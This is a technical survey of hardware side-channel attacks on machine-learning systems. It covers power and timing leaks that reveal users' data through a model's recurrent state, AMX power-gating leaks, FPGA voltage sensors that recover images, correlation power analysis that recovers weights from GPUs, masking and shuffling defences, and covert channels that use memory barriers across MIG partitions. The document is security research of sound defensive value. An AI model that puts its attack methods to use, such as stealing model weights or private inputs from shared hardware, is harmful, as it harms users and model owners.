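The attack applies to language models with a recurrent state. An ordinary transformer's key-value cache grows with every token. Some newer models, such as Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3 Super, replace part of this cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that changes with each token. If a service keeps this state between requests, a user's earlier text still affects how the model processes later text, even when the later text is public.

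The target was Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, which is also a mixture-of-experts model. Its router selects six experts per token in each of 40 layers. The recurrent state influences those choices, so the same eight tokens can activate different experts for two users. The observer can measure how long the work took but cannot see which experts ran.

To turn the choice of experts into a difference in time, the service processes 16 sessions together. One belongs to the victim, and the other 15 are copies of a reference session with a public history. In each layer, the software runs an expert once for all the sessions that need it. Suppose the reference session uses experts 1 to 6 and the victim's session uses experts 1 to 4, 9 and 12. The victim then adds two experts to the work. Over all 40 layers and eight tokens, the extra work is:

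$$Z = \sum_{\ell=1}^{40} \sum_{t=1}^{8} \left| R_{\ell t} \setminus A_{\ell t} \right|$$

Here $R_{\ell t}$ is the set of experts that the victim's session uses in layer $\ell$ for token $t$, and $A_{\ell t}$ is the set that the reference session uses. The expression inside the sum counts the experts in $R_{\ell t}$ that are not in $A_{\ell t}$. A batch of only reference sessions runs 40 × 8 × 6 = 1,920 groups of expert computations. In a check on 32 sessions, a target session added between 209 and 465 groups, an increase of 11% to 24%.

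The victim model ran in a MIG instance on an A100, and an unprivileged account read whole-device power every 20 milliseconds. The researchers repeated each batch until the run lasted tens of seconds. The observer found when power dropped and subtracted the corresponding time for a batch containing only reference sessions. In one check, the difference averaged 1.09 seconds, or about 54 readings. Four reference sessions gave four differences per person, and a model trained on people of known age used them to estimate each person's age.

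The users were 300 synthetic authors of online comments, and the researchers reserved 60 for the final test. The table gives the average error in years.

| What came from the victim's session | Estimate from power | Estimate from exact expert choices | Always guessing the median age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state only | 7.78 | 7.56 | 11.33 |
| Everything the service had saved | 9.64 | 8.32 | 11.33 |

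The first version shows that the recurrent state leaks, because everything else came from a public session. In the second version, which is closer to a real service, the attack's error is less than two years lower than with guessing. When the estimator received only measurements of the reference sessions, its error was about 11 years in both versions, so the improvement comes from the victim's data.

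The attacker needs a lot of access for this modest result. It must know the model and calibrate its measurements on 24 other people during the same session. In the second version, it can also add requests to the victim's saved session, although it cannot read the replies. Measuring one person takes 320 seconds. The account that read the power was on the host rather than in a neighbouring instance, but a separate test confirmed that a container with its own small instance could get the same reading.

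Turning telemetry off would remove this power signal, but it would not help if the service told the requester when each run finished, because the attack uses power only to infer how long the work took.

Fu and colleagues also tested whether data still leaks when the amount of work stays the same. On a separate programmable board, they kept the sequence of operations fixed and varied only the numbers in the recurrent state. A classifier trained on power measurements from a probe correctly identified which of four private conditions each user had mentioned for 51 of 64 users. It was correct for 18 of 64 when the board processed public data instead. A fixed schedule therefore does not protect the data from someone who can measure power finely enough.

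### When power management changes timing

Timing can reveal power use even when an attacker cannot read the power sensors. A processor that reaches its power limit lowers its clock frequency, and usually its voltage too. According to the power formula, cutting both by 10% reduces dynamic power by about 27%. The lower frequency also slows programs down, so data that cause a lot of switching can take longer to process than data that cause little.

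Hertzbleed, a 2022 attack, used this effect to steal encryption keys over a network. Sanjaya and colleagues explain that the attackers sent crafted inputs to two implementations of SIKE, a key-exchange algorithm. Each input tested a guess about one bit of the key by triggering thousands of operations with high or low power use. The resulting change in clock frequency measurably changed the response time, and the attackers recovered the full key. Hertzbleed did not target neural networks.

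A processor can also save power by switching off idle parts, which is called power gating. Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025), in *GATEBLEED*, found that this leaves a much larger timing signal in Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a matrix multiplier that Intel builds into the cores of its recent Xeon server processors. The longer AMX is idle, the longer it takes to wake up. One multiplication took 50 clock cycles right after earlier use. After increasingly long breaks, it took 600, 6,000, 9,000 and finally 20,000 cycles, or about 10 microseconds. The delays remained when the researchers fixed the clock frequency, so frequency scaling was not the cause.

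An attacker that shares a core with the victim can use these delays. After the operating system switches from the victim's program to the attacker's, the attacker times its own AMX multiplication. A fast result means the victim used AMX recently.

Kalyanapu and colleagues tested this on a small transformer with two experts of different depths. One had 24 layers, and the other had between 10 and 22. The attacker tried to work out which one had processed a sentence:

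| Difference in layers | 8 or more | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 98% | 96% | 90% | 82% | 69% | 46% |

Guessing would be right about half the time. The researchers modelled the network on Mixtral. But Mixtral's experts are all the same size, as in most mixture-of-experts models, so the attack would probably reveal little about which expert such a model chose. It is more relevant to models that spend different amounts of computation on different inputs.

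Early-exit networks do this by stopping once their confidence in an answer is high enough. Confidence tends to be higher for training examples, so AMX often goes idle sooner on them. On a 24-layer transformer that could stop after layer 12, the attack distinguished training examples from new ones with 81% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. It correctly flagged 78% of the training examples and wrongly flagged 16% of the others. In a later article on the same attack, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues describe the 100% and 81% figures as upper bounds for their setup.

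One common defence pads the shorter path with dummy instructions so that every input takes equally long. It does not stop this attack, because the dummy instructions don't use AMX, so the unit powers down while they run. On a small image classifier whose two paths took essentially the same time, the attack recognised early exits with 99.7% accuracy.

Intel confirmed the findings, and Lenovo released firmware in June 2024 that blocks the most serious variants. Keeping AMX always awake would also remove the signal, but it increased power use by up to 12% in the researchers' tests. Keeping it in its deepest sleep state between operations used no extra power but slowed the workload by 35%. Giving each customer its own cores should stop other customers from measuring AMX directly, although a remote user may still notice a difference in response time.

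*THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) found another leak in AMX, which runs faster when it multiplies zeros. A program with 1,000 multiplications took 54,005 cycles when none of the values were zero, 45,953 when half were, and 38,747 when all were. The researchers suspect that AMX skips some of the work when a value is zero. Unlike Hertzbleed, this effect remains when the clock frequency is fixed.

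Researchers have used leakage through shared power to find out which weights in a network were zero. The attacker can run on a different core from the victim, but it has to choose the network's inputs and time the replies. Changing an input from zero to a non-zero value slows the calculation only if the weight applied to it is not zero.

The attacker sends a random pattern of zeros and non-zeros, then the opposite pattern, and keeps the slower of the two if the difference is large enough. It then counts how often each position held zero and how often it held a non-zero value in the patterns it kept. The two counts should be about equal if the weight at that position is zero, while non-zero values appear more often for any other weight.

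After 50 minutes, the attack had correctly classified all 64 weights of a single-layer network as zero or nonzero. That is 76.8 bits per hour, compared with a maximum of 10.5 for Hertzbleed according to Dizani and colleagues. At 76.8 bits per hour, finding the zeros among 7 billion weights would still take more than 10,000 years, and the attack doesn't reveal the values of the other weights. A deeper network would also be harder to attack, because the attacker cannot directly choose the inputs to its later layers.

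### Voltage sensors on a shared FPGA

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that customers can reconfigure by loading their own circuit designs. Companies use FPGAs to speed up neural networks and other tasks. If two customers shared an FPGA, neither could directly access the other's data, but either could build a voltage sensor from ordinary logic.

The usual sensor is a time-to-digital converter. It sends a clock edge (a change from 0 to 1) through a long chain of logic elements and records how far the edge has travelled when the next clock edge arrives. When the victim draws more current, the voltage drops and the edge does not get as far. *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs* (Moini, Tian and colleagues, 2020) uses a chain of 256 elements. The edge takes between 5 and 25 picoseconds to pass each element, depending on the chip.

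With a 50 MHz clock, for example, the edge has 20 nanoseconds to travel. If a drop in voltage slows it by 0.5%, it falls about 0.1 nanoseconds behind, or four elements at 25 picoseconds each. An adjustable delay before the chain takes up part of the 20 nanoseconds. The attacker sets this delay so that the edge normally stops within the chain and the sensor can register either a rise or a fall in voltage.

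Moini and colleagues used the sensor to recover pictures of handwritten digits from a neural network on the same chip, whose weights were all either +1 or −1. The network's first layer took in one pixel per clock cycle, so each of the 784 readings corresponded to one pixel of a 28 × 28 image. The bright pixels of the digit caused more switching than the dark background, and therefore a larger drop in voltage. The attacker, who did not need to know the weights, averaged many runs with the same image, filtered out slow changes in voltage and marked every pixel whose reading passed a threshold as part of the digit.

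On one laboratory board, the digit was recognisable after about 200 runs. After 3,000 runs and some image clean-up, the correlation between the recovered and original images was 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match, and 0.66 with the sensor on the opposite side of the chip. On Amazon's F1 cloud machines, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.55, after 6,000 runs according to the survey *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021).

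Amazon assigns each F1 FPGA to one customer at a time, so the researchers loaded both the victim's and the attacker's circuits themselves. Etim and colleagues report that Amazon also assigns the newer F2 FPGAs this way. The attack therefore doesn't currently threaten customers of these services unless they include another company's circuit in their own design, since that circuit could contain a hidden sensor. It would also be a risk if providers went ahead with plans to share FPGAs between customers.

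The sensors can also reveal a network's architecture. *DeepStrike* (2021) reports that layers of different types and sizes produced distinct patterns on a sensor running at 200 MHz. The attacker used these patterns to decide when to induce a fault.

Etim and colleagues tried to recover colour photographs, which are harder to recover than digits because neighbouring pixels can have many different values. Their victim ran just one filter of a network's first layer, on images of 224 × 224 pixels. They slowed the victim to 25 MHz, half the speed of the sensor, and amplified its power signal. The sensor could store only $2^{20}$ readings, or about 21 milliseconds of data, which covered half an image, so the victim had to process each image twice. Collecting the data took about 33 minutes per image, almost all of it spent transferring readings to another computer.

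The victim's circuit determines how much of the picture the attacker can recover. The attacker can measure each colour separately if the circuit processes red, green and blue one after another, but gets only a greyscale image if it processes them together. The researchers used a machine-learning model to add plausible colours to the greyscale images, but the results looked pale or unnatural. All these reconstructions assume that power rises with a pixel's brightness. Etim and colleagues call this a best case, because power follows the Hamming weight more closely.

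They also tested how much the Hamming weights reveal about a picture's content. In software, they replaced every pixel in 50,000 photographs with its Hamming weight, then used classifiers trained on such images to identify the subject. The best classifier was right 74% of the time, with 1,000 possible answers. They assumed that the attacker recovers every Hamming weight perfectly, and they tested only nine photographs on the hardware.

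A defence that changed the pixels' Hamming weights harmed the victim more than the attacker. At its mildest setting, it reduced the accuracy of the victim's VGG-19 classifier from 72% to 29%, while the accuracy of the attacker's version fell only from 64% to 61%. The defence changed each pixel's Hamming weight by only one, but this often changed the pixel's brightness considerably.

The slow clock is another reason for caution, because neural-network circuits on cloud FPGAs typically run at 100 to 300 MHz. The earlier attack on digits may be more realistic in this respect. Moini and colleagues, who carried it out, list clocks of 50 to 120 MHz, although Etim and colleagues state that the victim ran at 1 to 5 MHz. However, the attacker only had to separate bright pixels from dark ones.

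### Sampling rate and averaging

NVIDIA's telemetry updates only tens of times a second, according to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), so reading it more often adds no information. An A100 running at 1.4 GHz completes 28 million clock cycles in the 20 milliseconds between two readings. A single reading can blend the power of many kernels, which hides individual operations. The paper still cites work that reliably detected language-model training from one reading per second, as long as the operator was not trying to hide it.

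An attacker who averages $N$ runs reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, provided the noise is independent from run to run. Averaging the 200 runs that made a digit recognisable reduces noise about 14-fold, and averaging 3,000 runs reduces it about 55-fold. This works only if the secret stays the same across runs and the attacker can align the measurements in time.

| Experiment | Measurements | Repetition | What the attacker recovered |
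|---|---|---|---|
| Energon | 7 per second | 120 seconds of inference | Model family and size, from a known list |
| Recurrent state | 50 per second | 320 seconds per person | Age, with an average error of 7.8 to 9.6 years |
| GateBleed | One timing after each turn by the victim | Several turns | Depth of computation, which hints at training data |
| Thor | One timing per query | 50 minutes of queries | Which of 64 weights were zero |
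| FPGA, digits | 50 to 120 million per second | 3,000 runs on local boards | Outline of a digit |
| FPGA, photographs | 50 million per second | At least two runs, with a slowed and amplified victim | Approximate image |

Averaging measurements of a user's input is difficult because a service normally processes each prompt once. The age experiment avoided this problem by reusing a saved session, and the FPGA experiments had the victim process the same image repeatedly. Weights stay the same from one query to the next, so an attacker can keep averaging for as long as they have access. External current probes can take millions of samples per second and, with enough repetitions, have recovered individual weights from some devices.

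## Recovering weights with a physical probe, and masking against it

An oscilloscope attached to a probe can take 10 billion samples a second, or about ten for each clock cycle of a small GPU. At that resolution, a trace reflects the numbers the chip is processing, and an attacker can use correlation power analysis to work out the weights.

### Correlation power analysis

The attacker must know the network's inputs and tests guesses about one weight at a time. Suppose a chip multiplies the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 5 by a secret weight that is either 3 or 5. For each guess, the attacker calculates the products and uses the number of one-bits in each product (its Hamming weight) to predict the chip's power consumption.

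| Input | Product if the weight is 3 | One-bits | Product if the weight is 5 | One-bits | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (11) | 2 | 5 (101) | 2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 6 (110) | 2 | 10 (1010) | 2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 9 (1001) | 2 | 15 (1111) | 4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 15 (1111) | 4 | 25 (11001) | 3 | 3.8 |

The attacker then calculates how closely each column of predictions $h_i$ follows the measurements $m_i$:

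$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})(m_i - \bar{m})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})^2 \, \sum_i (m_i - \bar{m})^2}}$$

For a weight of 3, this gives $2.6/\sqrt{3 \times 2.3}$, or about 0.99. For a weight of 5, it gives $0.7/\sqrt{2.75 \times 2.3}$, or about 0.28. The attacker concludes that the weight is 3. The units of the measurement don't matter, so the attacker doesn't need to know how much power one bit uses.

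A guess of 6 would have scored exactly as well as 3, because doubling a binary number only shifts its digits. Attackers can often resolve such ties by looking at the next steps of the calculation. A layer adds each product to a running total:

$$z_{i+1} = z_i + w_i x_i$$

Once the attacker knows the first weight, they can calculate the running total and test guesses for the second weight, and so on. Each new total overwrites the old one in a register, so attackers often predict power consumption from the number of bits that flip between the two, called the Hamming distance.

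In a real trace, the rest of the chip adds noise, and even the right guess may have a correlation of only 0.01. Wrong guesses also correlate slightly by chance, typically by about $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ traces. To stand out among thousands of wrong guesses, the right one needs a correlation about five times that size, which gives:

$$N \approx \frac{25}{r^2}$$

A correlation of 0.1 therefore requires about 2,500 traces, 0.01 requires 250,000, and 0.001 requires 25 million. These estimates are optimistic, because guesses close to the true weight produce nearly the same predictions and are harder to rule out.

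*SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) surveys physical attacks on neural networks. In every attack on weights that it lists, the attacker knew the inputs and either knew the architecture or extracted it first.

### From microcontrollers to tensor cores

In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues attacked small networks on a microcontroller, a simple processor that runs one instruction after another. They recovered the number of layers and neurons, the activation functions and the weights. The survey by Horváth and colleagues lists 7 bits of each 32-bit weight as recovered. According to *BlackJack* (2023), that was enough to rebuild networks with less than 1% loss of accuracy. Such attacks need few traces; in *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025), Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues succeeded with a few hundred on a similar chip.

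GPUs are harder targets because many threads run at once and their timing varies between runs. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) were the first to recover weights from GPUs. They used two of NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers for devices such as robots and cameras. They removed the heatsinks, cooled the chips with a fan and placed a probe between capacitors near the processor. An attacker would first use an identical board to find out when each weight affects the trace.

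Horvath and colleagues targeted EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of weights. On the Jetson Nano, they recovered 9,564 parameters, stored as 16-bit floating-point numbers, from the first two layers. This took up to 20 million traces and ten days of measurement. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, they recovered 316 of the first layer's 8-bit weights with at most 3 million traces, collected in a day. After that, each weight took five or six minutes of computing.

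The attack on the Orin Nano stopped at the first layer because the GPU uses an instruction that multiplies four inputs by four weights and stores only the total. The researchers avoided this problem in the first layer by using images with a single channel. In later layers, an attacker would have to guess four weights together, testing $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) combinations.

Large models mostly run on tensor cores, which are GPU units that multiply small matrices in a single instruction. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 of the 8-bit weights in the first layer of a two-layer network running on the tensor cores of an Orin Nano. The parallel hardware helped the attack because one instruction multiplies each weight by 16 different inputs, so the researchers could predict the bit flips in all 16 results together.

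The researchers give the average number of traces per weight as 100,000 in one place and 300,000 in another. For one weight, they reduced this to about 10,000 by combining three of the intermediate results that depended on that weight. The attack requires a probe close to the exposed chip and control over the inputs. The researchers set three of every four inputs to zero so that each stored result depended on only one unknown weight.

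The same team measured an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, with an antenna 100 cm away and a pane of glass in between. The card was running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about 1 billion weights. The signal clearly showed how many tokens the model generated. To test for weight leakage in each of three matrices, the researchers assumed that an attacker already knew seven weights, then tried to recover an eighth.

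Horvath and colleagues collected 2 million traces, 500 for each of 4,000 inputs. For three weights, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth among 5,106 candidates. Guessing would put it around 2,500th on average, so the weights leak at this distance, but the attack identified only one of the three correctly. They describe the attack as not yet practical and say metal shielding would prevent it.

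### Could an attacker steal a frontier model this way?

The largest commercial models may have a trillion weights or more. At the *BarraCUDA* rate of six minutes per weight, 10,000 machines would need about eight years to recover 7 billion weights and more than 1,100 years to recover a trillion. These times could fall a lot, because the computing time depends on the number of traces, and newer attacks need fewer.

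Network depth may be a more lasting obstacle. Horvath and colleagues expected deeper layers to need no more traces than early ones, but *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) found that deeper layers need more. Three researchers worked on both papers. The 2026 paper simulated an attacker who could observe the number of flipped bits without noise, and counted the traces needed to build a copy as accurate as the original.

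| Target | Layers | Weights | Traces needed without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

For comparison, the same kind of attack recovers a full key for AES, a standard cipher, from fewer than ten traces. ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11, so its depth probably explains most of the difference. The failed attempt on ResNet-18 used more than $5,000 of computing.

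Qaiss and colleagues give two main reasons for the difficulty. First, a trained classifier discards detail at successive layers, so the inputs to its deeper layers vary less, which makes it harder to tell one guess from another. The earlier GPU attack used random weights rather than trained ones, so it was a poor guide to deeper layers. When they tried similar random weights, the numbers overflowed by the fourth layer and the attack failed.

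The second reason is rounding. In 16-bit floating point, the numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.0078 apart. If the running total is 8, adding either 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so no measurement of the total can distinguish the two. Even 150,000 noise-free traces were not enough to recover every weight of the small classifier exactly.

Noise makes the attack much harder. With noise similar to that in the Jetson measurements, recovering just the first layer of a network required more than 10 million traces.

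Other features of large models have mixed effects:

- **Low precision.** An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, compared with about 35,000 for a 16-bit weight in the range that attackers usually search. Integer sums also avoid the rounding problem. However, low-precision instructions often combine several weights in each result, and the attacker then has to guess them together.
- **Parallel units.** The Orin Nano has only eight compute units, far fewer than a data-centre GPU. Horvath and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use several probes, at a higher cost. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier attack on a highly parallel chip that worked only for filters with one input and one output channel.
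- **Batching.** Processing 16 inputs together on the Orin Nano increased the traces needed from about 300,000 to 500,000. The effect was small because that GPU can run only a limited number of threads at once. A larger GPU would do more of the work simultaneously. In a commercial service, the batch would also include other customers' prompts, which the attacker doesn't know and which would act as noise.

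Language models are also harder to attack than image classifiers because they convert each token into a fixed list of numbers, so an attacker who chooses the text still can't set individual numbers to zero. *Kraken* describes a way to find a single weight by testing up to $2^{44}$ combinations, or about 18 trillion. However, this method requires the attacker to hold some of the numbers constant while changing others, which the researchers say might take laser-induced faults.

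The attacker would also need to get a probe near a data-centre GPU and run millions of known inputs without anyone noticing. Recovering all the weights of a frontier model is impractical with the published methods. That could change if researchers solve the depth problem, but they have not yet done so for a 21-layer image classifier, even in a noise-free simulation.

### What an attacker can do with some of the weights

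An attacker can benefit from an inexact copy. The 5,000 traces in the table produced a classifier as accurate as the original despite many small errors in its weights. Later calculations remove the effects of some of these errors. For example, many networks replace every negative value with zero, so an error that changes a value from −3 to −2 has no effect on the next layer.

Recovering only the first few layers also helps an attacker. Qaiss and colleagues kept the recovered layers and retrained the rest. The more layers they recovered, the less training data they needed to match the original's accuracy. Adversarial images designed on these partial copies fooled the original more often than images designed on a model trained from scratch.

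Some companies adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Only these additional weights are secret. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, but a typical small adaptation, of rank 8, adds only 65,536. At six minutes per weight, one machine would take about nine months to find them all. *Kraken* presents such models as a more realistic target but does not demonstrate the attack on one.

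A probe can also reveal private information without recovering any weights. Sanjaya and Mishra (2026), in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, used power traces from microcontrollers to infer whether an image had been in a model's training data. In the best case, the attack scored a randomly chosen training image higher than a randomly chosen new one 91% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. Their attacker had an identical device and data similar to the training set.

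The risk is therefore greatest for small or lightly adapted models on devices that an attacker can buy and open. Designers of these devices have borrowed two main defences, masking and shuffling, from cryptography.

### Masking

Masking splits each secret-dependent value into random shares, and the chip processes the shares separately. Suppose the input is 7 and the weight is 3. The chip picks a random number, say 19, and splits the input into 19 and −12. It multiplies each share by 3, which gives 57 and −36. These add up to 21, the correct product. The random number changes every time, so an attacker who guesses the weight still cannot predict the power used for either share.

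*MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) presented the first neural-network hardware with masking, an FPGA design that recognised handwritten digits using weights of +1 and −1. Sums are easy to mask because the chip can add up each set of shares separately. The activation function is harder to mask because it depends on the sign of the full total. The design finds the sign with a chain of 19 small look-up tables, without ever combining the shares.

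Dubey and colleagues also found a leak that doesn't occur in most ciphers. Cryptographic arithmetic usually wraps around at a fixed limit, but a neural network uses ordinary subtraction, which can give a negative result. If a pixel's brightness is above 128 on a scale of 0 to 255, subtracting a random number from the same range gives a positive result about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for darker pixels. The sign of the result therefore reveals information about the pixel's brightness. To hide the sign, they used circuits that compute each sign bit together with its opposite, so that power use stays nearly constant.

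| | Without masking | With masking | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles per image | 3,192 | 7,248 | 2.3 times |
| Look-up tables | 20,296 | 55,508 | 2.7 times |
| Flip-flops (one-bit storage) | 18,733 | 33,290 | 1.8 times |

The unprotected design leaked its weights after about 200 traces. The masked design resisted a standard attack with 100,000 traces, but a second-order attack, which combines the leakage from both shares, succeeded after about 3,700. The sign-hiding circuits also leaked measurably after 40,000 traces. These figures come from a board with very little noise, so an attacker would need more traces on most real devices.

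Using more shares would make the designers' masking stronger, because the attacker would have to combine more measurements, but it would also add a lot of overhead. *Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) describes the overhead of masking as quadratic, so doubling the number of shares roughly quadruples it. A later design that masked an entire network took 3.5 times as long and 5.9 times the area, according to Puškáč and colleagues. They add that researchers broke another, more efficient version by using heat to make it leak.

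Horvath and colleagues suggest a measure with less overhead for 16-bit networks. Most layers add a constant called a bias at the end of each sum. If the chip started with the bias instead, the attacker would have to guess the bias and the first weight together, which would raise the number of combinations from about 65,000 to 4.3 billion. This doesn't work for the 8-bit networks in their tests, which store the bias in a different format.

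### Shuffling

Shuffling changes the order of the multiplications at random each time the network runs. With 100 multiplications, the one the attacker is targeting occurs at any given position in 1% of traces. The correlation at that position falls about 100-fold, so by the formula above the attacker needs about 10,000 times as many traces. An attacker who adds up the power over all 100 positions can reduce this to about 100 times, because the total always includes the targeted multiplication.

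In tests of *BlackJack*, which shuffles with a dedicated circuit, one network rebuilt from the recovered weights was 11.7% accurate. Puškáč and colleagues cite an estimate that attacking a small network would take 47 million measurements if software shuffled both its neurons and its multiplications.

The shuffling software can itself leak. The usual method, the Fisher-Yates algorithm, repeatedly swaps two items, picking a random position each time by dividing a random number and keeping the remainder. Researchers found that the power used by this division reveals the position, which lets an attacker undo the swaps and put the trace back in order.

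Puškáč and colleagues fixed this leak by masking the calculation of the position. On a microcontroller, their attack still failed after 50,000 traces, although it could recover a weight's sign. The protected network took 4% to 10% longer than one without shuffling, a much smaller slowdown than masking causes. It also needed two extra lists, each about as long as its largest layer. The test network had only 19 neurons, including its inputs. Larger layers allow more possible orders and should be harder to attack. Shuffling does not hide the architecture, since the number of neurons remained visible in the traces.

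### Skipping calculations at random

A defence called MACPruning tried to protect the weights while reducing computation. In the first layer of an image classifier, it randomly skips pixels that matter little to the result, often with a probability of 50% each, and always processes the important ones. The traces no longer line up, and the attacker doesn't know which inputs went into each sum. MACPruning's designers calculated that the number of traces needed for an attack would grow exponentially.

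Casalino and colleagues broke this defence in January 2026. The original code was not public, so they wrote their own version from the published description and ran it on a microcontroller. Their program took one path for important pixels, another for unimportant pixels it processed and a third for unimportant pixels it skipped. Each path left a pattern of a different length in the trace. The researchers used these patterns to label every step, then extracted the important steps and lined them up.

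They then ran ordinary correlation power analysis on seven weights in each of five neurons. With fewer than 50,000 traces, they recovered 24 of the 25 important weights, compared with 3 when they did not realign the traces. They also recovered all ten unimportant weights, because the processor leaked information about each weight while working on the next one. In these tests, they assumed the attacker had already recovered the earlier weights in each neuron.

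Rewriting the program so that important and unimportant pixels follow the same path would probably not hide which are which. An attacker could still see which pixels the chip skips, and the chip never skips an important one. An unimportant pixel has a 50% chance of being processed in a single run, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of being processed in all of 20 runs. Casalino and colleagues described this second attack without testing it. They conclude that any version of MACPruning would have this weakness, because it chooses which pixels to skip by importance.

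## Partitioned GPUs and what still crosses the partition

Under Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), each instance has its own compute units, L2 cache slices, memory controllers and memory channels. Instances share no L2 sets, so they cannot evict each other's cached data, which should stop attacks such as Prime+Probe.

NVIDIA also relies on the partition for confidential computing. Without MIG, each protected workload needs at least one whole GPU. The second version of MIG, which arrived with the H100 in 2022, should let a protected workload run in a single MIG instance. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's documentation for this design describes cache attacks as mitigated.

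Gu and colleagues tested the partition on an H100. A program in one instance filled every L2 set it could reach, waited while a program in another instance read and wrote memory, launched kernels and made various driver calls, then counted how many of its cache lines had been evicted. Over 1,000 repetitions, reads and writes in one instance never evicted the other's data. Only closing a program did so, because it flushed the L2 cache across the entire GPU. Most programs close only once, so an attacker would learn little from this.

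The partition therefore protects the contents of the cache. The known leaks come from operations that affect the whole chip and from components that MIG does not divide.

### Memory barriers that reach every instance

Gu and colleagues found the first such operation by running NVIDIA's profiling tool on a kernel that only counted upwards in a loop and hardly used memory. The tool recorded about 2,000 L2 requests when the other instance was idle, and about 43,000 when a program on it kept launching kernels. Almost all the extra requests were memory barriers.

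A memory barrier makes a thread finish its earlier reads and writes before it starts later ones. Few programs use barriers directly, but the driver appears to issue them whenever a program launches a kernel, copies, clears or frees memory, or starts or closes. To check this, the researchers wrote a kernel that only issued barriers, and the profiler in the other instance counted up to 194,000 of them. Barriers affected the other instance when they covered the whole GPU or the whole system, but not when they covered only one group of threads. The researchers suspect that the wider barriers trigger an operation in every instance's cache slices.

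An attacker with an ordinary co-tenant's access usually can't use the profiler, so it has to detect the barriers by timing its own memory reads. Ordinary reads took 0.6% longer on average when the other instance kept launching kernels, but individual timings varied too much to be reliable.

The researchers found a better instruction, LD.STRONG.GPU, by studying the machine code of NVIDIA's libraries. It is a load with stricter memory-ordering rules, and they found no official description of it. It slowed by only 0.7%, or about 11 cycles in 1,570, but its timing was much steadier. The attacker runs it on about 12,000 threads at once and averages the results, which clearly separates periods with and without barriers.

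A cooperating sender can use this as a covert channel by launching kernels to send a 1 and staying idle to send a 0. Gu and colleagues measured its capacity, which takes errors into account:

$$C = R\,\bigl(1 - H(e)\bigr), \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

Here $R$ is the number of bits sent per second and $e$ is the fraction that arrive wrong. For example, a channel that sends 2,000 bits per second with 5% errors has a capacity of about 1,430 bits per second. If half the bits are wrong, the receiver learns nothing, so the capacity is zero.

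The highest capacity on the H100 was 1.57 kilobits per second. Sending a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights would take more than two years at that rate, but a short secret such as an encryption key would take less than a second.

### Identifying models and counting tokens

The same signal leaks information about a victim that isn't cooperating, because neural networks launch many kernels. In a single query, GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, launched about 19,000 kernels but copied memory only 905 times and cleared it 72 times.

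Gu and colleagues recorded 300 traces for each of 20 public language models, using varied prompts. Each trace lasted three seconds, with a reading every 0.2 milliseconds. A classifier identified the model with an average F1 score of 94.3%, compared with about 5% for guessing. None of the models had more than about 3 billion weights.

The attacker can also estimate an answer's length from how long decode takes. Decode launches many short kernels in quick succession, so its signal is stronger than that of prefill, where launches are further apart.

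For GPT-Neo answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the attack found the exact number of tokens 97.4% of the time. GPT-Neo's timing helps explain this accuracy: it took about 1.8 seconds to produce 31 tokens, so each extra token added almost 60 milliseconds, enough time for nearly 300 of the attacker's readings.

Prompt length was harder to estimate because the model processes all the prompt's tokens together, during prefill. The attack could distinguish lengths about 15 tokens apart with over 90% accuracy. On Llama 3.2 1B, prefill was so short that the length was very difficult to estimate.

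The researchers also tried several smaller tests:

- **Mixture-of-experts prompts.** The classifier distinguished 20 prompts of equal length with an F1 score of 99%. The prompts sent their tokens to different experts, which changed the launch pattern. The attacker had already profiled all 20, so this does not show that it could read an unfamiliar prompt.
- **Traffic images.** An object detector does more work when a picture contains more objects. The attack sorted 50 traffic-camera images into light and heavy traffic with an F1 score of 83%.
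- **Social networks.** The attack identified which of five known networks a graph-search program was processing, with an F1 score of 98.4%.

### Limits and defences for the barrier attack

The token counts rely on the victim processing one prompt at a time. If it processes several together, the attacker may see when each answer ends but can't tell which prompt it answers. Gu and colleagues argue that a batch size of one is common on MIG because operators use small instances for lightly loaded services. That seems reasonable for personal use, but a busy service would normally batch its requests.

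Other tenants also add noise, since the attacker cannot tell whose barriers it has detected. With two extra workloads launching 3,000 kernels per second, the covert channel's capacity fell to 0.77 kilobits per second. The researchers did not report how such noise affected model identification or token counts. A third tenant running a language model could add even more noise, since GPT-Neo's 19,000 launches took at most three seconds, or more than 6,000 per second.

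The attack also depends on the GPU generation. It worked on an H200 as well as the H100. On the older A100 and A30, memory-management calls and the opening or closing of programs triggered barriers that reached other instances, but kernel launches did not. The covert channel therefore worked on these older GPUs, but the attacks on language models did not. A victim that keeps moving data between the GPU and the host might still be exposed.

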